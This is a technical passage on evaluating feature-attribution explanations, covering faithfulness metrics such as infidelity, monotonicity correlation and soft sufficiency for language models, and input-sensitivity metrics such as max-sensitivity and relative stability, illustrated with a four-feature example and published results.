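For pairs, the best attribution is (4.33, 2.33, 1.33, 1.33), with an infidelity of 0.22. A and D both score 0.67 because their differences from it happen to add the same amount to the infidelity. Even the best attribution doesn't reach zero, again because features 3 and 4 interact. An infidelity of 0.67 is therefore hard to interpret alone, since some of the error may come from the model's interactions and not from the explanation. With few enough features, the evaluator can find the best attribution by regression and report how much of the error was avoidable.

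The metric is still not arbitrary if the evaluator chooses perturbations that match what the attribution values are meant to represent. The evaluator can remove one feature at a time when the values represent the effects of individual features, and use Shapley-weighted subsets when they represent shares of the whole score.

### Monotonicity correlation

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from a different idea: a feature is important if the prediction would be imprecise without knowing its value. For each feature $i$, they calculate the expected loss

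$$e_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left[\ell\left(f(x),\ f(x_{-i}, X_i)\right)\right]$$

where $x_{-i}$ holds the other features at their actual values, $X_i$ is a random value for feature $i$, and $\ell$ measures how far the new output is from the original. To estimate it, the evaluator draws many values for the feature and averages the loss. Monotonicity correlation is the Spearman (rank) correlation between these losses and the absolute attributions.

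Suppose each feature of the example is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared change in the score. Feature 1 changes the score by 4 half the time, so its expected loss is 8. The other three features each have an expected loss of 2. B and D score a perfect 1, A scores 0.82, E scores −0.33, and C is undefined again. A scores below 1 because it ranks feature 2 above features 3 and 4. That ranking is correct if attributions are shares of the score, but not if they are the effects of changing one feature at a time. The metric considers only individual features, so it assumes the second interpretation, which is D's.

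It also uses only ranks, which is why B ties with D. Another metric from the same paper, non-sensitivity (a third, unrelated use of "sensitivity"), separates them. It counts the features that have zero attribution but affect the output, plus those that have non-zero attribution but don't affect it. B has three such errors and D has none.

Changing a single pixel has almost no effect on the output of most image classifiers, so the Quantus library calculates monotonicity correlation differently from the original definition. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), Quantus sorts the features by the size of their attributions, divides the sorted list into groups and perturbs each group several times. It then correlates each group's total attribution with its average squared effect on the output. Quantus scores are therefore not comparable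 with scores from the original definition, despite the shared name.

### Subset size, sampling noise and scale

The subset size can reverse a ranking. On pairs, A's faithfulness correlation is higher than B's (0.95 against 0.89), but on single features B scores 1 and A scores 0.94. Bhatt and colleagues' results for a model that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records show how unstable this can be in practice. The table gives the faithfulness correlation for two subset sizes and two kinds of replacement value:

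| | 10 features, zeros | 20 features, zeros | 10 features, averages | 20 features, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

A different method scores best in each column. SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, but one scores almost twice as high as the other in the first column. Some of the variation in scores presumably comes from estimation error or different settings rather than from differences in what the methods are meant to measure.

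Sampling also adds noise. A model with 30 features has about 30 million subsets of size 10, so the evaluator can test only a small sample, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be inaccurate for this reason. With 100 random subsets, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.3 could easily fall anywhere between 0.11 and 0.47. Using the same subsets for every method cancels much of this noise when the methods are compared.

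Scores also vary a lot from one input to the next. For plain gradients on a ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues found an average faithfulness correlation of 0.24 over 1,000 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.36. With only 50 photographs, the average would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is large enough to reverse the ranking of methods with similar scores. They sensibly calculate the difference between two methods on each photograph and put a confidence interval around the average difference.

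Infidelity depends on the scale of the attributions, while correlation does not. Doubling every value in A leaves its correlations unchanged but raises its single-removal infidelity from 0.5 to 5. Because many heatmaps have no meaningful units, Yeh and colleagues first multiply each explanation by the number that minimizes its error. With this rescaling, A and its doubled version both score 0.45, and B improves from 7 to 3. This is reasonable for heatmaps, but it corrects the 8 points that B wrongly attributes to feature 1 before B is scored. If people will read the attributions as points of the score, the evaluator shouldn't rescale them.

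The metrics can also disagree about real networks. On VGG, an older image network, Satkiewicz and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the image to raise the class's score and uses the total change as the heatmap. Gradient ascent had much lower infidelity (18.5 against 75.8), but Integrated Gradients had higher monotonicity correlation (0.379 against 0.234). Satkiewicz and colleagues put most weight on infidelity because its perturbations can account for the way neighbouring pixels form edges and textures. But they also used patches for faithfulness correlation, so this isn't much of a reason to prefer infidelity to that metric. Their own method does best on infidelity, which is a reason to look at the other metrics too.

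### Explanations built from the test's own perturbations

Each distribution of perturbations has a best explanation, so anyone who knows the distribution can calculate that explanation and get the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues did this for a test that removes random squares from an image. On CIFAR-10, their explanation had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and 16.03 for Integrated Gradients. They describe this result as expected. When they drew the perturbations the way SHAP does, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Neither result is evidence that one method is more faithful in general.

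The better evidence for infidelity is an experiment in which 16 people used explanations to guess which half of a picture a model had relied on. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and one model was trained to rely on the image and another on the caption. Participants guessed correctly 88% of the time with the explanation optimized for low infidelity. With three gradient-based explanations, whose infidelities were 0.35 to 0.55, they were close to chance at 47% to 53%. However, the optimized explanation used perturbations that removed one half of the picture at a time, so it was designed to answer the same question as the participants. The experiment supports matching the perturbations to the question more than it supports infidelity as a general measure of quality.

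In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) aim to eliminate the dependence on perturbations. They rewrite faithfulness correlation, infidelity and monotonicity correlation as a single formula, the correlation between summed attributions and changes in the output. For infidelity, this drops the penalty for attributions of the wrong scale. They prove that an explanation with the highest possible correlation on every collection of feature subsets would be optimal on all three metrics and on several deletion metrics.

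The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, but none exists for the four-feature model. With Pearson correlation, the best score on single features requires equal attributions for features 2, 3 and 4, while the best score on pairs requires a higher attribution for feature 2 than for features 3 and 4. Guo and colleagues also train a network to produce explanations. Its training objective includes this correlation, and they filtered its training examples with all ten of their evaluation metrics. The network achieved the best overall results on those ten metrics, which is unsurprising given how it was trained.

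### Soft perturbation for language models

Zhao and Aletras's gentler form of deletion used attribution values as probabilities. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a test for text-generating language models that scales the attributions to between 0 and 1, then keeps each prompt token with a probability equal to its scaled attribution. If a token is dropped, the test sets its whole embedding (the token's vector) to zero.

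Let $\Delta$ be the Hellinger distance between the model's original probabilities for the next token and its new ones, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two have nothing in common. $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. The two metrics are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

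where $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ comes from keeping each token with probability $s_i$, its scaled attribution, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ from removing it with that probability. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that an explanation with a higher average attribution keeps more of the prompt. Its soft sufficiency will tend to be higher even if it has no idea which tokens matter. They demonstrated this with Llama 3.1-8B on film reviews:

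| | Tokens kept on average | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |

Random attributions come second on sufficiency, just behind Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method for combining gradients with attention. The table is less convincing about comprehensiveness, because random attributions also remove the most tokens there but get an unremarkable score.

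Huang and Chan's correction makes every explanation keep the same expected share of the prompt, $\pi$. They raise each attribution to a power $\alpha$ and search for the value that gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. They repeat this for shares from 5% to 95%, average 15 random draws at each, and report the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, $\pi$ is the expected share removed.

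In the four-feature model, if we scale A and C so that their largest value is 0.8, A becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and C becomes 0.8 for every feature. On average, A then keeps 1.6 features and a score of 4.08, while C keeps 3.2 features and a score of 6.08. C's score is higher because it keeps twice as many features. If we instead fix $\pi$ at 0.4, A doesn't change, but C falls to 0.4 for every feature and its average score drops to 2.72, below A's 4.08.

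The correction has two drawbacks. An attribution and its square now get identical results, because the search for $\alpha$ undoes the difference, so the test no longer checks the exact attribution values. Also, zero raised to any positive power $\alpha$ is still zero, so if an explanation gives half of the tokens exactly zero, the test can't keep more than half of the prompt.

Huang and Chan compared nine sets of attributions, including the random control, on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. These are some of the average areas for Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, another small open model:

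| | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

After the correction, the random control ranks last on sufficiency for both models, as intended, though no method clearly leads. The comprehensiveness results are much less reassuring. Random attributions scored higher than attention on Llama and higher than gradient × input on Mistral. On one of the film-review datasets, random attributions had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods on Mistral.

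Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on Llama it would come fourth without one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Scores on that dataset range from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with less than 1 on all the others. A score above 1 means that removing part of the prompt changed the output more than blanking the whole prompt, so the blank prompt may be a poor reference point for that task. Huang and Chan also used these metrics to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, separately for each dataset and model, which gives it a further advantage.

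The methods beat random attributions only when $\pi$ was above roughly one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important tokens in the wrong order. On the larger Llama 3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM again had the highest average comprehensiveness (0.420, against 0.416 for attention), but attention had the highest sufficiency.

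In a further test, they froze the attention weights at their values for the original prompt, so that the model couldn't redirect its attention when tokens were removed. Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness for Llama but stayed first for Mistral. With the weights frozen, the test measures which tokens supplied content through the original attention pattern, rather than which tokens the model could use. An evaluator would have to decide which of these the explanation is meant to identify before interpreting the change in ranking.

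## Measuring how much an explanation shifts under small input changes

If two loan applicants' records differ by a few dollars and the model scores them alike, they would expect the same reasons for a refusal. Input sensitivity measures how much an attribution method's explanations differ in such cases.

The evaluator calculates it as follows:

1. Choose a neighbourhood of the input, for example every input within a distance $r$ of it.
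2. Draw nearby inputs and discard any for which the model predicts a different class.
3. Recompute the explanation for each remaining input, with the same method and settings.
4. Measure the distance between each new explanation and the original one.
5. Take the maximum or the mean of these distances.
6. Repeat for many inputs and average the results.

Let $a(x)$ be the attribution that a method gives at input $x$. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change within the neighbourhood. Bhatt and colleagues also use average sensitivity, the mean change over neighbours drawn from a distribution $P$:

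$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \lVert a(x')-a(x)\rVert \qquad \text{SENS}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P}\,\lVert a(x')-a(x)\rVert$$

The maximum change matters most if someone might alter an input on purpose to get a convenient explanation. But as Subhash and colleagues point out, a few isolated neighbours can determine the maximum even if the explanation barely changes anywhere else. The average change is a better guide to ordinary use. Both come from the same computations, so there is little reason not to report both.

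### Dividing by the size of the input change

Neither score considers how far away the neighbour was. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by that distance:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

This is a local Lipschitz estimate. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't consider any value ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. In one test, they searched for the worst neighbour of a photograph of a bull mastiff. The image they found looked almost the same, and the network's probability for the breed moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap was very different.

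Multiplying the true maximum of this ratio by $r$ gives an upper limit on max-sensitivity. The limit is useless if the explanation jumps. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model's gradient is (1, 0) at the input (20, 11.9) and (0, 1) at (20, 12.1). The explanation changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.2, so the ratio is about 7. If we move both points a hundred times closer to the boundary at 12, the ratio rises to about 700, though the change is still 1.41. Gradients of many image networks jump like this because the networks use ReLU units, whose slope switches abruptly between 0 and 1. Max-sensitivity stays finite in such cases, so it is the safer choice for gradients.

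Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes, so that methods with very different ranges of values can be compared. Their three metrics have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{a(x)-a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon)}$$

where the division by $a(x)$ is feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The metrics differ in $\Delta$:

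| Metric | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\left\lVert (x-x')/x \right\rVert$, the percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | $\left\lVert (R_x-R_{x'})/R_x \right\rVert$, the percentage change in the values $R$ inside a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | $\left\lVert h(x)-h(x') \right\rVert$, the change in the logits $h$ |

Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The hidden-layer version is for cases where a network predicts the same class for two inputs but reaches it in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on points arranged in circles and shifted some of them slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but the hidden values of some shifted points were closer to those of the other class, so a faithful explanation might well change for those points.

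They scored six attribution methods and a random control on three tabular datasets, using 100 test points and 50 perturbations of each. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method on relative representation stability and relative output stability. Every method scored lower on relative input stability than on the other two metrics, but this difference doesn't mean much because the metrics' denominators have different scales.

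The denominator can also measure change in concepts that people find meaningful. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), explanations assign values to concepts, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit. An explanation is stable if these values change little when the concepts change little, even if many pixels differ.

### One small step in the four-feature model

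Suppose feature 3 of the example rises from 1 to 1.1, which raises the score from 8 to 8.2. The gradient for feature 4 is $2x_3$, so the gradient changes from (4, 2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2, 2.2). The pair's contribution rises to 2.2, and the Shapley values split it equally, so A changes from (4, 2, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 1.1, 1.1). C stays at (2, 2, 2, 2).

| | Gradient | Shapley values (A) | Constant (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
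| Distance between explanations | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Change per unit of input | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Relative input stability | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Relative output stability | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

C gets a perfect score on every row because it ignores the input. The gradient and A swap ranks between rows. The gradient changes more per unit of input, but its change of 0.2 is only 10% of one value, whereas A has two values that each change by 10%.

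Testing one neighbour isn't enough to find the maximum, however. If feature 1 rises by 0.1 instead, the gradient doesn't change, while A's first value goes from 4 to 4.4, a ratio of 4. Searching every direction in a small neighbourhood gives a local Lipschitz estimate of about 4 for A and 2 for the gradient. The largest values of relative input stability are about 2 for A and 1 for the gradient. A is therefore more sensitive than the gradient on both metrics, and the reversal came from testing only one direction.

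A's high score isn't really a fault, because A measures the contribution of the model's first term, $4x_1$, which has to grow with $x_1$. The gradient measures the contribution per unit of $x_1$, which is always 4. Yeh and colleagues argue that these two kinds of explanation should be compared separately.

D's two derivations also give different results here. The drop from removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone is now 2.2, so the single-removal drops are (4, 2, 2.2, 2.2), with a ratio of 2.83, compared with 2 for the gradient. Two methods can give identical attributions for an input and still differ in sensitivity, so the evaluator needs the method itself as well as its attributions for one input.

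### Which inputs count as neighbours

The radius should reflect a difference that users would consider negligible, and features with different units need different amounts of noise. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a model that detects attacks on internet-connected devices, sets the noise for each feature to 1% of its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. It perturbs only nine continuous traffic statistics and accepts a perturbed input only if the predicted class is unchanged and the confidence is similar.

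*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) counts an input as a neighbour only if it lies within a distance $\rho$ of the original and its logit for the predicted class is within $\delta$ of the original's. In the example, raising feature 3 to 1.1 changes the score by 0.2, so the changed input counts as a neighbour if $\delta$ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.1. Requiring only the same predicted class would include inputs on which the model is much less confident.

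Random noise is unsuitable for categorical features and may produce records that can't exist. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used real neighbours for a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical features, taking the maximum over pairs in a test set of about 600 people. Using real neighbours avoids impossible records, but there may be few of them, and in data with many features even the nearest may be far away.

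Bhatt and colleagues also use real data points, and their results show that scores computed with different radii are hard to compare. They report that sensitivity falls as the radius grows. Max-sensitivity at a fixed input cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. The reported drop may occur because many inputs have no real neighbours within a small radius, so enlarging the radius changes which inputs enter the average.

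Their figures for SHAP in two experiments don't follow a clear pattern either. On the sepsis model, max-sensitivity was 0.006 at radius 4 and 0.83 at radius 10. On census income data, it was 0.68 at radius 1 and 0.060 at radius 2. Other settings may have differed between the experiments, but anyone who read only one of these numbers would get a very misleading idea of how stable SHAP is.

### Values, ranks or the top few features

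The evaluator also has to decide what kind of change matters. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), Euclidean distance measures absolute change in the attributions, while cosine distance emphasizes changes in relative importance. For example, doubling every attribution produces a large Euclidean distance but a cosine distance of zero.

Rank correlation ignores the attribution values, so it is erratic when features are nearly tied. In the example, the gradient starts with features 2, 3 and 4 tied, and the small step moves feature 4 ahead, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.82 between the two rankings. The correlation would also be 0.82 if feature 3 had risen by a millionth instead. For C, rank correlation is undefined because all four features tie.

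If users see only the top few features, the natural measure is the Jaccard similarity between the top features before and after the input change, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Replacing one feature in a top three leaves two shared features out of four, a similarity of 0.5. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* also reports Spearman correlation, cosine similarity and a normalized distance between the attribution values, which is sensible because the measures can give different results.

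Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows how much they can disagree. He trained a random forest to predict income from census records, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band without retraining the model. He explained 120 predictions with KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that samples subsets of features. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the attribution for age although their predicted class stayed the same. But the rankings barely moved, with median correlations above 0.979. Someone who reads only the order of the features would hardly notice the change. (With three bands, ages shifted by 6.4 years on average, so not all of these were small input changes.)

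### Normalizing the explanations

Sensitivity measured on raw attributions depends on their scale. Multiplying every attribution by 10 makes max-sensitivity ten times as large, so a method that produces small values looks stable. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by first scaling each explanation to length 1. The scores are also easier to interpret this way, because two unrelated heatmaps with positive and negative values are then about 1.41 apart. For ImageNet photographs, max-sensitivity was 1.16 for gradients multiplied by the image and 0.93 for Integrated Gradients, which includes a similar multiplication. Input changes within the neighbourhood could therefore make these heatmaps lose much of their resemblance to the original.

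Scaling explanations to length 1 makes them appear less sensitive to input changes if their attributions share a large constant. In the example, the gradient's two explanations are 0.034 apart after scaling. Adding 10 to every attribution before scaling reduces the distance to 0.007, even though adding 10 doesn't change the differences between features.

This matters for methods designed to be stable. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) follow the path from the baseline to the input and divide each change in the score among the features, with a temperature setting that controls how evenly it is divided. They report that their method is on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one, with similar results on deletion and insertion. They acknowledge that a higher temperature makes the attribution more even and less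 discriminating. At a very high temperature, every feature in the example would get 2, as in C. Part of a gain like this can come from the even spread alone, and a rank-based distance would help show how much.

Percentage changes remove the units but give too much weight to features that hardly matter. Suppose the example had a fifth feature whose gradient doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 when feature 3 rose to 1.1. The gradient's relative input stability would go from 1 to about 10, although the doubling would be too small to see in a bar chart. Exact zeros are worse because they can make the percentage change undefined. If B is the rule that gives the whole score to feature 1, it changes from (8, 0, 0, 0) to (8.2, 0, 0, 0), and the metric divides zero by zero for the other three features. The same problem occurs in the input wherever a pixel is black or an account balance is zero.

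The evaluator can avoid most of this by dividing the change in the whole explanation by the length of the whole explanation. For the small step in feature 3, the result is 0.038 for the gradient and 0.030 for A, which restores the original order.

The floor $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero in the denominator, but it can determine the stability value. If feature 1 rises by 0.1 and feature 2 falls by 0.2, the two effects on the example's score cancel exactly. Explanation A changes to (4.4, 1.6, 1, 1), a relative change of 0.22, so its relative output stability is 22 if $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and 224 if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. An evaluator should report $\epsilon$ and how often it took effect.

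### A sampled maximum is only a lower limit

Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random neighbours of the input, in which each pixel changes by at most 0.1. The largest change in the explanation across these neighbours can't exceed the true maximum, but it can be far below it. Suppose an explanation changes in proportion to the total brightness added to an image of 10,000 pixels. In the worst case, every pixel brightens by 0.1, for a total of 1,000. In random neighbours, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the largest total among 50 of them is typically about 14, so the estimate would be less than 2% of the true maximum.

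Searching for a nearby input that changes the explanation a lot works better than sampling neighbours at random. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose each new neighbour. They allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. A longer search can raise the maximum found but never lower it, so unequal budgets favour the methods with the shorter search. A low maximum is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the search may have missed a worse neighbour, whereas a high maximum comes with a specific neighbour that anyone can check.

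Even random sampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 inputs and 50 neighbours each, the evaluator needs 5,100 explanations per method. Patel's KernelSHAP explanations took roughly 2.5 seconds each, so 5,100 of them would take about three and a half hours.

### Explainers that vary between runs

LIME and KernelSHAP sample at random, so running them twice on the same input can give different explanations. If the evaluator runs them once on each neighbour, the score reflects both this variation and the effect of the input change.

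The random part can easily be the larger one. Suppose an explainer estimates A's four values with independent errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. Two runs on the same input will typically be about 0.28 apart. When feature 3 rises by 0.1, the true Shapley values change by 0.14, but the measured distance will typically be about 0.32, so the apparent change per unit of input is 3.2 instead of 1.41. If feature 3 rises by only 0.01, the apparent ratio is about 28, because the error stays the same size while the denominator shrinks. Taking the maximum over many neighbours inflates the ratio further because it selects the largest errors.

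Random sampling error may have affected Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's finding that LIME and SHAP are less stable than gradient-based methods. They don't mention fixing the random seeds, which determine the samples an explainer draws. Searching for the largest ratio of explanation change to input change would also tend to favour very close neighbours, where random error inflates the ratio most.

To separate the two effects, the evaluator can first run the explainer several times on the unchanged input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for LIME and averages the Spearman correlation $\rho_s$ over all pairs of $R$ runs:

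$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{s<t} \rho_s\left(a^{(s)}(x),\ a^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

where $a^{(s)}(x)$ is the explanation from run $s$. For a correction to the sensitivity score, squared distances are more useful. If runs are independent and $V(x)$ is the sum of the variances of the attributions at $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{a}(x)-\hat{a}(x')\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{a}(x)-\bar{a}(x')\rVert^2 + V(x) + V(x')$$

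where $\hat{a}$ is the result of one run and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all possible runs. Two runs on the same input have an expected squared distance of $2V(x)$, so the evaluator can estimate both variances from repeated runs and subtract them. In the example, the average squared distance between the two inputs is 0.10 and the random part is 0.08. The remaining 0.02 is the square of the true change, 0.14. This works for averages but not for the maximum.

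Another remedy is to use the same seeds for the original and the changed input, so that much of the random error is the same in both explanations and cancels. Patel did this and also measured a noise floor, which is how much the attribution for age changed between runs with different seeds on the unchanged input. KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor with all six sets of age bands, by median factors of 2.4 to 59, while LIME's exceeded its floor with only two.

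In the other four cases, someone who sees a single LIME explanation before and after the change to the age bands couldn't tell its effect from ordinary variation between runs. The age bands may still have had an effect, since a real change can be smaller than the floor. Patel also notes that the change comes from runs with the same seed and the floor from runs with different seeds, so the two aren't entirely comparable.

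Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use repeated runs to find out how much of a ranking is reliable. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separability is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(t),q(t))\,dt}{\int \max(p(t),q(t))\,dt}$$

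which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from each other by at least a threshold, which they set at 0.9. For two bell curves of equal width, this requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

With a random forest on four tabular datasets, SHAP was at least as $k$-stable as LIME for 74% to 100% of inputs. On two of the datasets, SHAP drew so many samples that its attributions were practically the same in every run. The score doesn't measure faithfulness, since an explainer that always returned the same four distinct numbers would get the maximum score.

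Evaluators can use separability to decide which changes in rank to count as sensitivity to the input. If two features already swap ranks between runs on the same input, a swap on a neighbouring input is no evidence of sensitivity. Separability doesn't itself measure input sensitivity, because the input stays fixed.

However, $k$-stability compares the top features only with each other, so it can miss uncertainty about which features belong in the top $k$. If an explainer estimates A with small errors, features 1, 2 and 3 are well separated, and so are 1, 2 and 4. The explanation is therefore 3-stable, even though chance decides whether feature 3 or feature 4 ranks third. Conti and colleagues also describe a group version, which compares every selected feature with every feature left out. A's top two features pass this test but its top three fail, so an evaluator comparing top sets between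 neighbouring inputs should use the top two.

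## Telling an unstable explanation from an unstable model

A low sensitivity score is good only if the explanation should not have changed. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation such as C gets a perfect score. A faithful explanation has to change when the model starts relying on different features, which worsens its score. Subhash and colleagues add that a strict limit on the local Lipschitz ratio makes explanations insensitive to all small input changes, including those that alter the prediction. They therefore recommend maximizing stability subject to a faithfulness requirement.

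Some researchers still treat stability as a way to achieve faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover explanations that reflect the model's reasoning. That can't be true of C, but if an explanation does depend on the model and still changes sharply between similar inputs, something is wrong with either the explainer or the model, and it's worth finding out which.

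### A fixed class is not enough

Discarding neighbours with a different predicted class doesn't solve this problem, because the model's behaviour can still vary a lot within a class. Suppose the features are yes-or-no entries on an application, so the smallest possible change is flipping one, and the model approves anyone who scores above 5. Switching off feature 3 lowers an applicant's score from 8 to 6, which is still enough for approval. But removing feature 3 or 4 now has no effect, so the drops from removing single features change from (4, 2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 0, 0). The distance between these is 2.83, which a sensitivity test counts as instability, even though an explanation that kept the old values would be wrong.

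*NoiseGrad* (2021) defines robustness more strictly, requiring the prediction to stay approximately the same. That would exclude this neighbour if "prediction" means the score, but a model can also reach the same score in different ways. The applications (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) both score 6, but the first gets 2 of its points from the pair, while the second gets 2 from feature 2 instead. Their Shapley values are (4, 0, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 0, 0), and both are correct.

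### What the fragility studies established

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed that an image's heatmap can change greatly while the image looks the same and keeps its predicted label. Subhash and colleagues describe the step-by-step searches that found such images. One search lowered the attributions of the top-ranked pixels, another raised those of a chosen region, and a third moved the heatmap's centre of mass. Ghorbani and colleagues worried about medical scans, where such a change could draw attention away from a malignant tumour.

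These searches showed that bad cases exist very close to ordinary images and can't be detected from the image or the label. They didn't show how often ordinary noise has this effect. They also didn't show that the explainer caused the instability, because a network can assign the same label while relying on different pixels.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric reason why gradients are fragile. Inputs that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns sharply where the surface bends sharply. They found that these surfaces appear to be highly curved in neural networks.

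In two dimensions, suppose the inputs with a given score form a circle. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by about half a degree, but the same step along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees. The score stays the same in both cases. According to the geometric account, then, much of the instability comes from the shape of the model. The gradient still gives the correct local slope at every point, but the geometry doesn't show whether the local slope is what people want to know.

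Kindermans and colleagues devised a test in which a change in the explanation can't be caused by a change in the model's behaviour. They added the same constant to every input feature and kept the output unchanged by having the network undo the shift, for example through a different bias in its first layer. We can do the same with the four-feature model by adding 1 to every feature and having the model subtract 1 from each before it calculates the score. The input is now (2, 2, 2, 2) and the score is still 8.

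| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 2, 2, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (4, 2, 2, 2) | (8, 4, 4, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of 0 | (4, 2, 1, 1) | (8, 4, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved to 1 | | (4, 2, 1, 1) |

With the baseline left at 0, Integrated Gradients doubles the first two attributions and drops the pair. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, so the cause must be the explainer or its settings. Here it is the baseline setting, because zero no longer represents an absent feature, and moving the baseline along with the data restores the original explanation. We can learn little from this test about ordinary neighbours, which don't come with a model that compensates for the change. Kindermans and colleagues also judged the differences by looking at heatmaps rather than by calculating a score.

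### Neighbours that the model treats alike

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to tell an unstable explanation from an unstable model by using only neighbours whose logit for the predicted class is within $\delta$ of the original input's. Their score is the average distance between the original input's explanation and the explanations of these neighbours.

They illustrate the problem with noisy copies of an example image. When they added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to the pixels, the network misclassified about half of the copies. At ±0.06, it misclassified 85%. When the noise was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. All the copies were close to the original by the usual distance measures. One image can't show how common this is, but here an evaluator who discarded the misclassified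 copies would be left with neighbours on which the network was probably much less confident.

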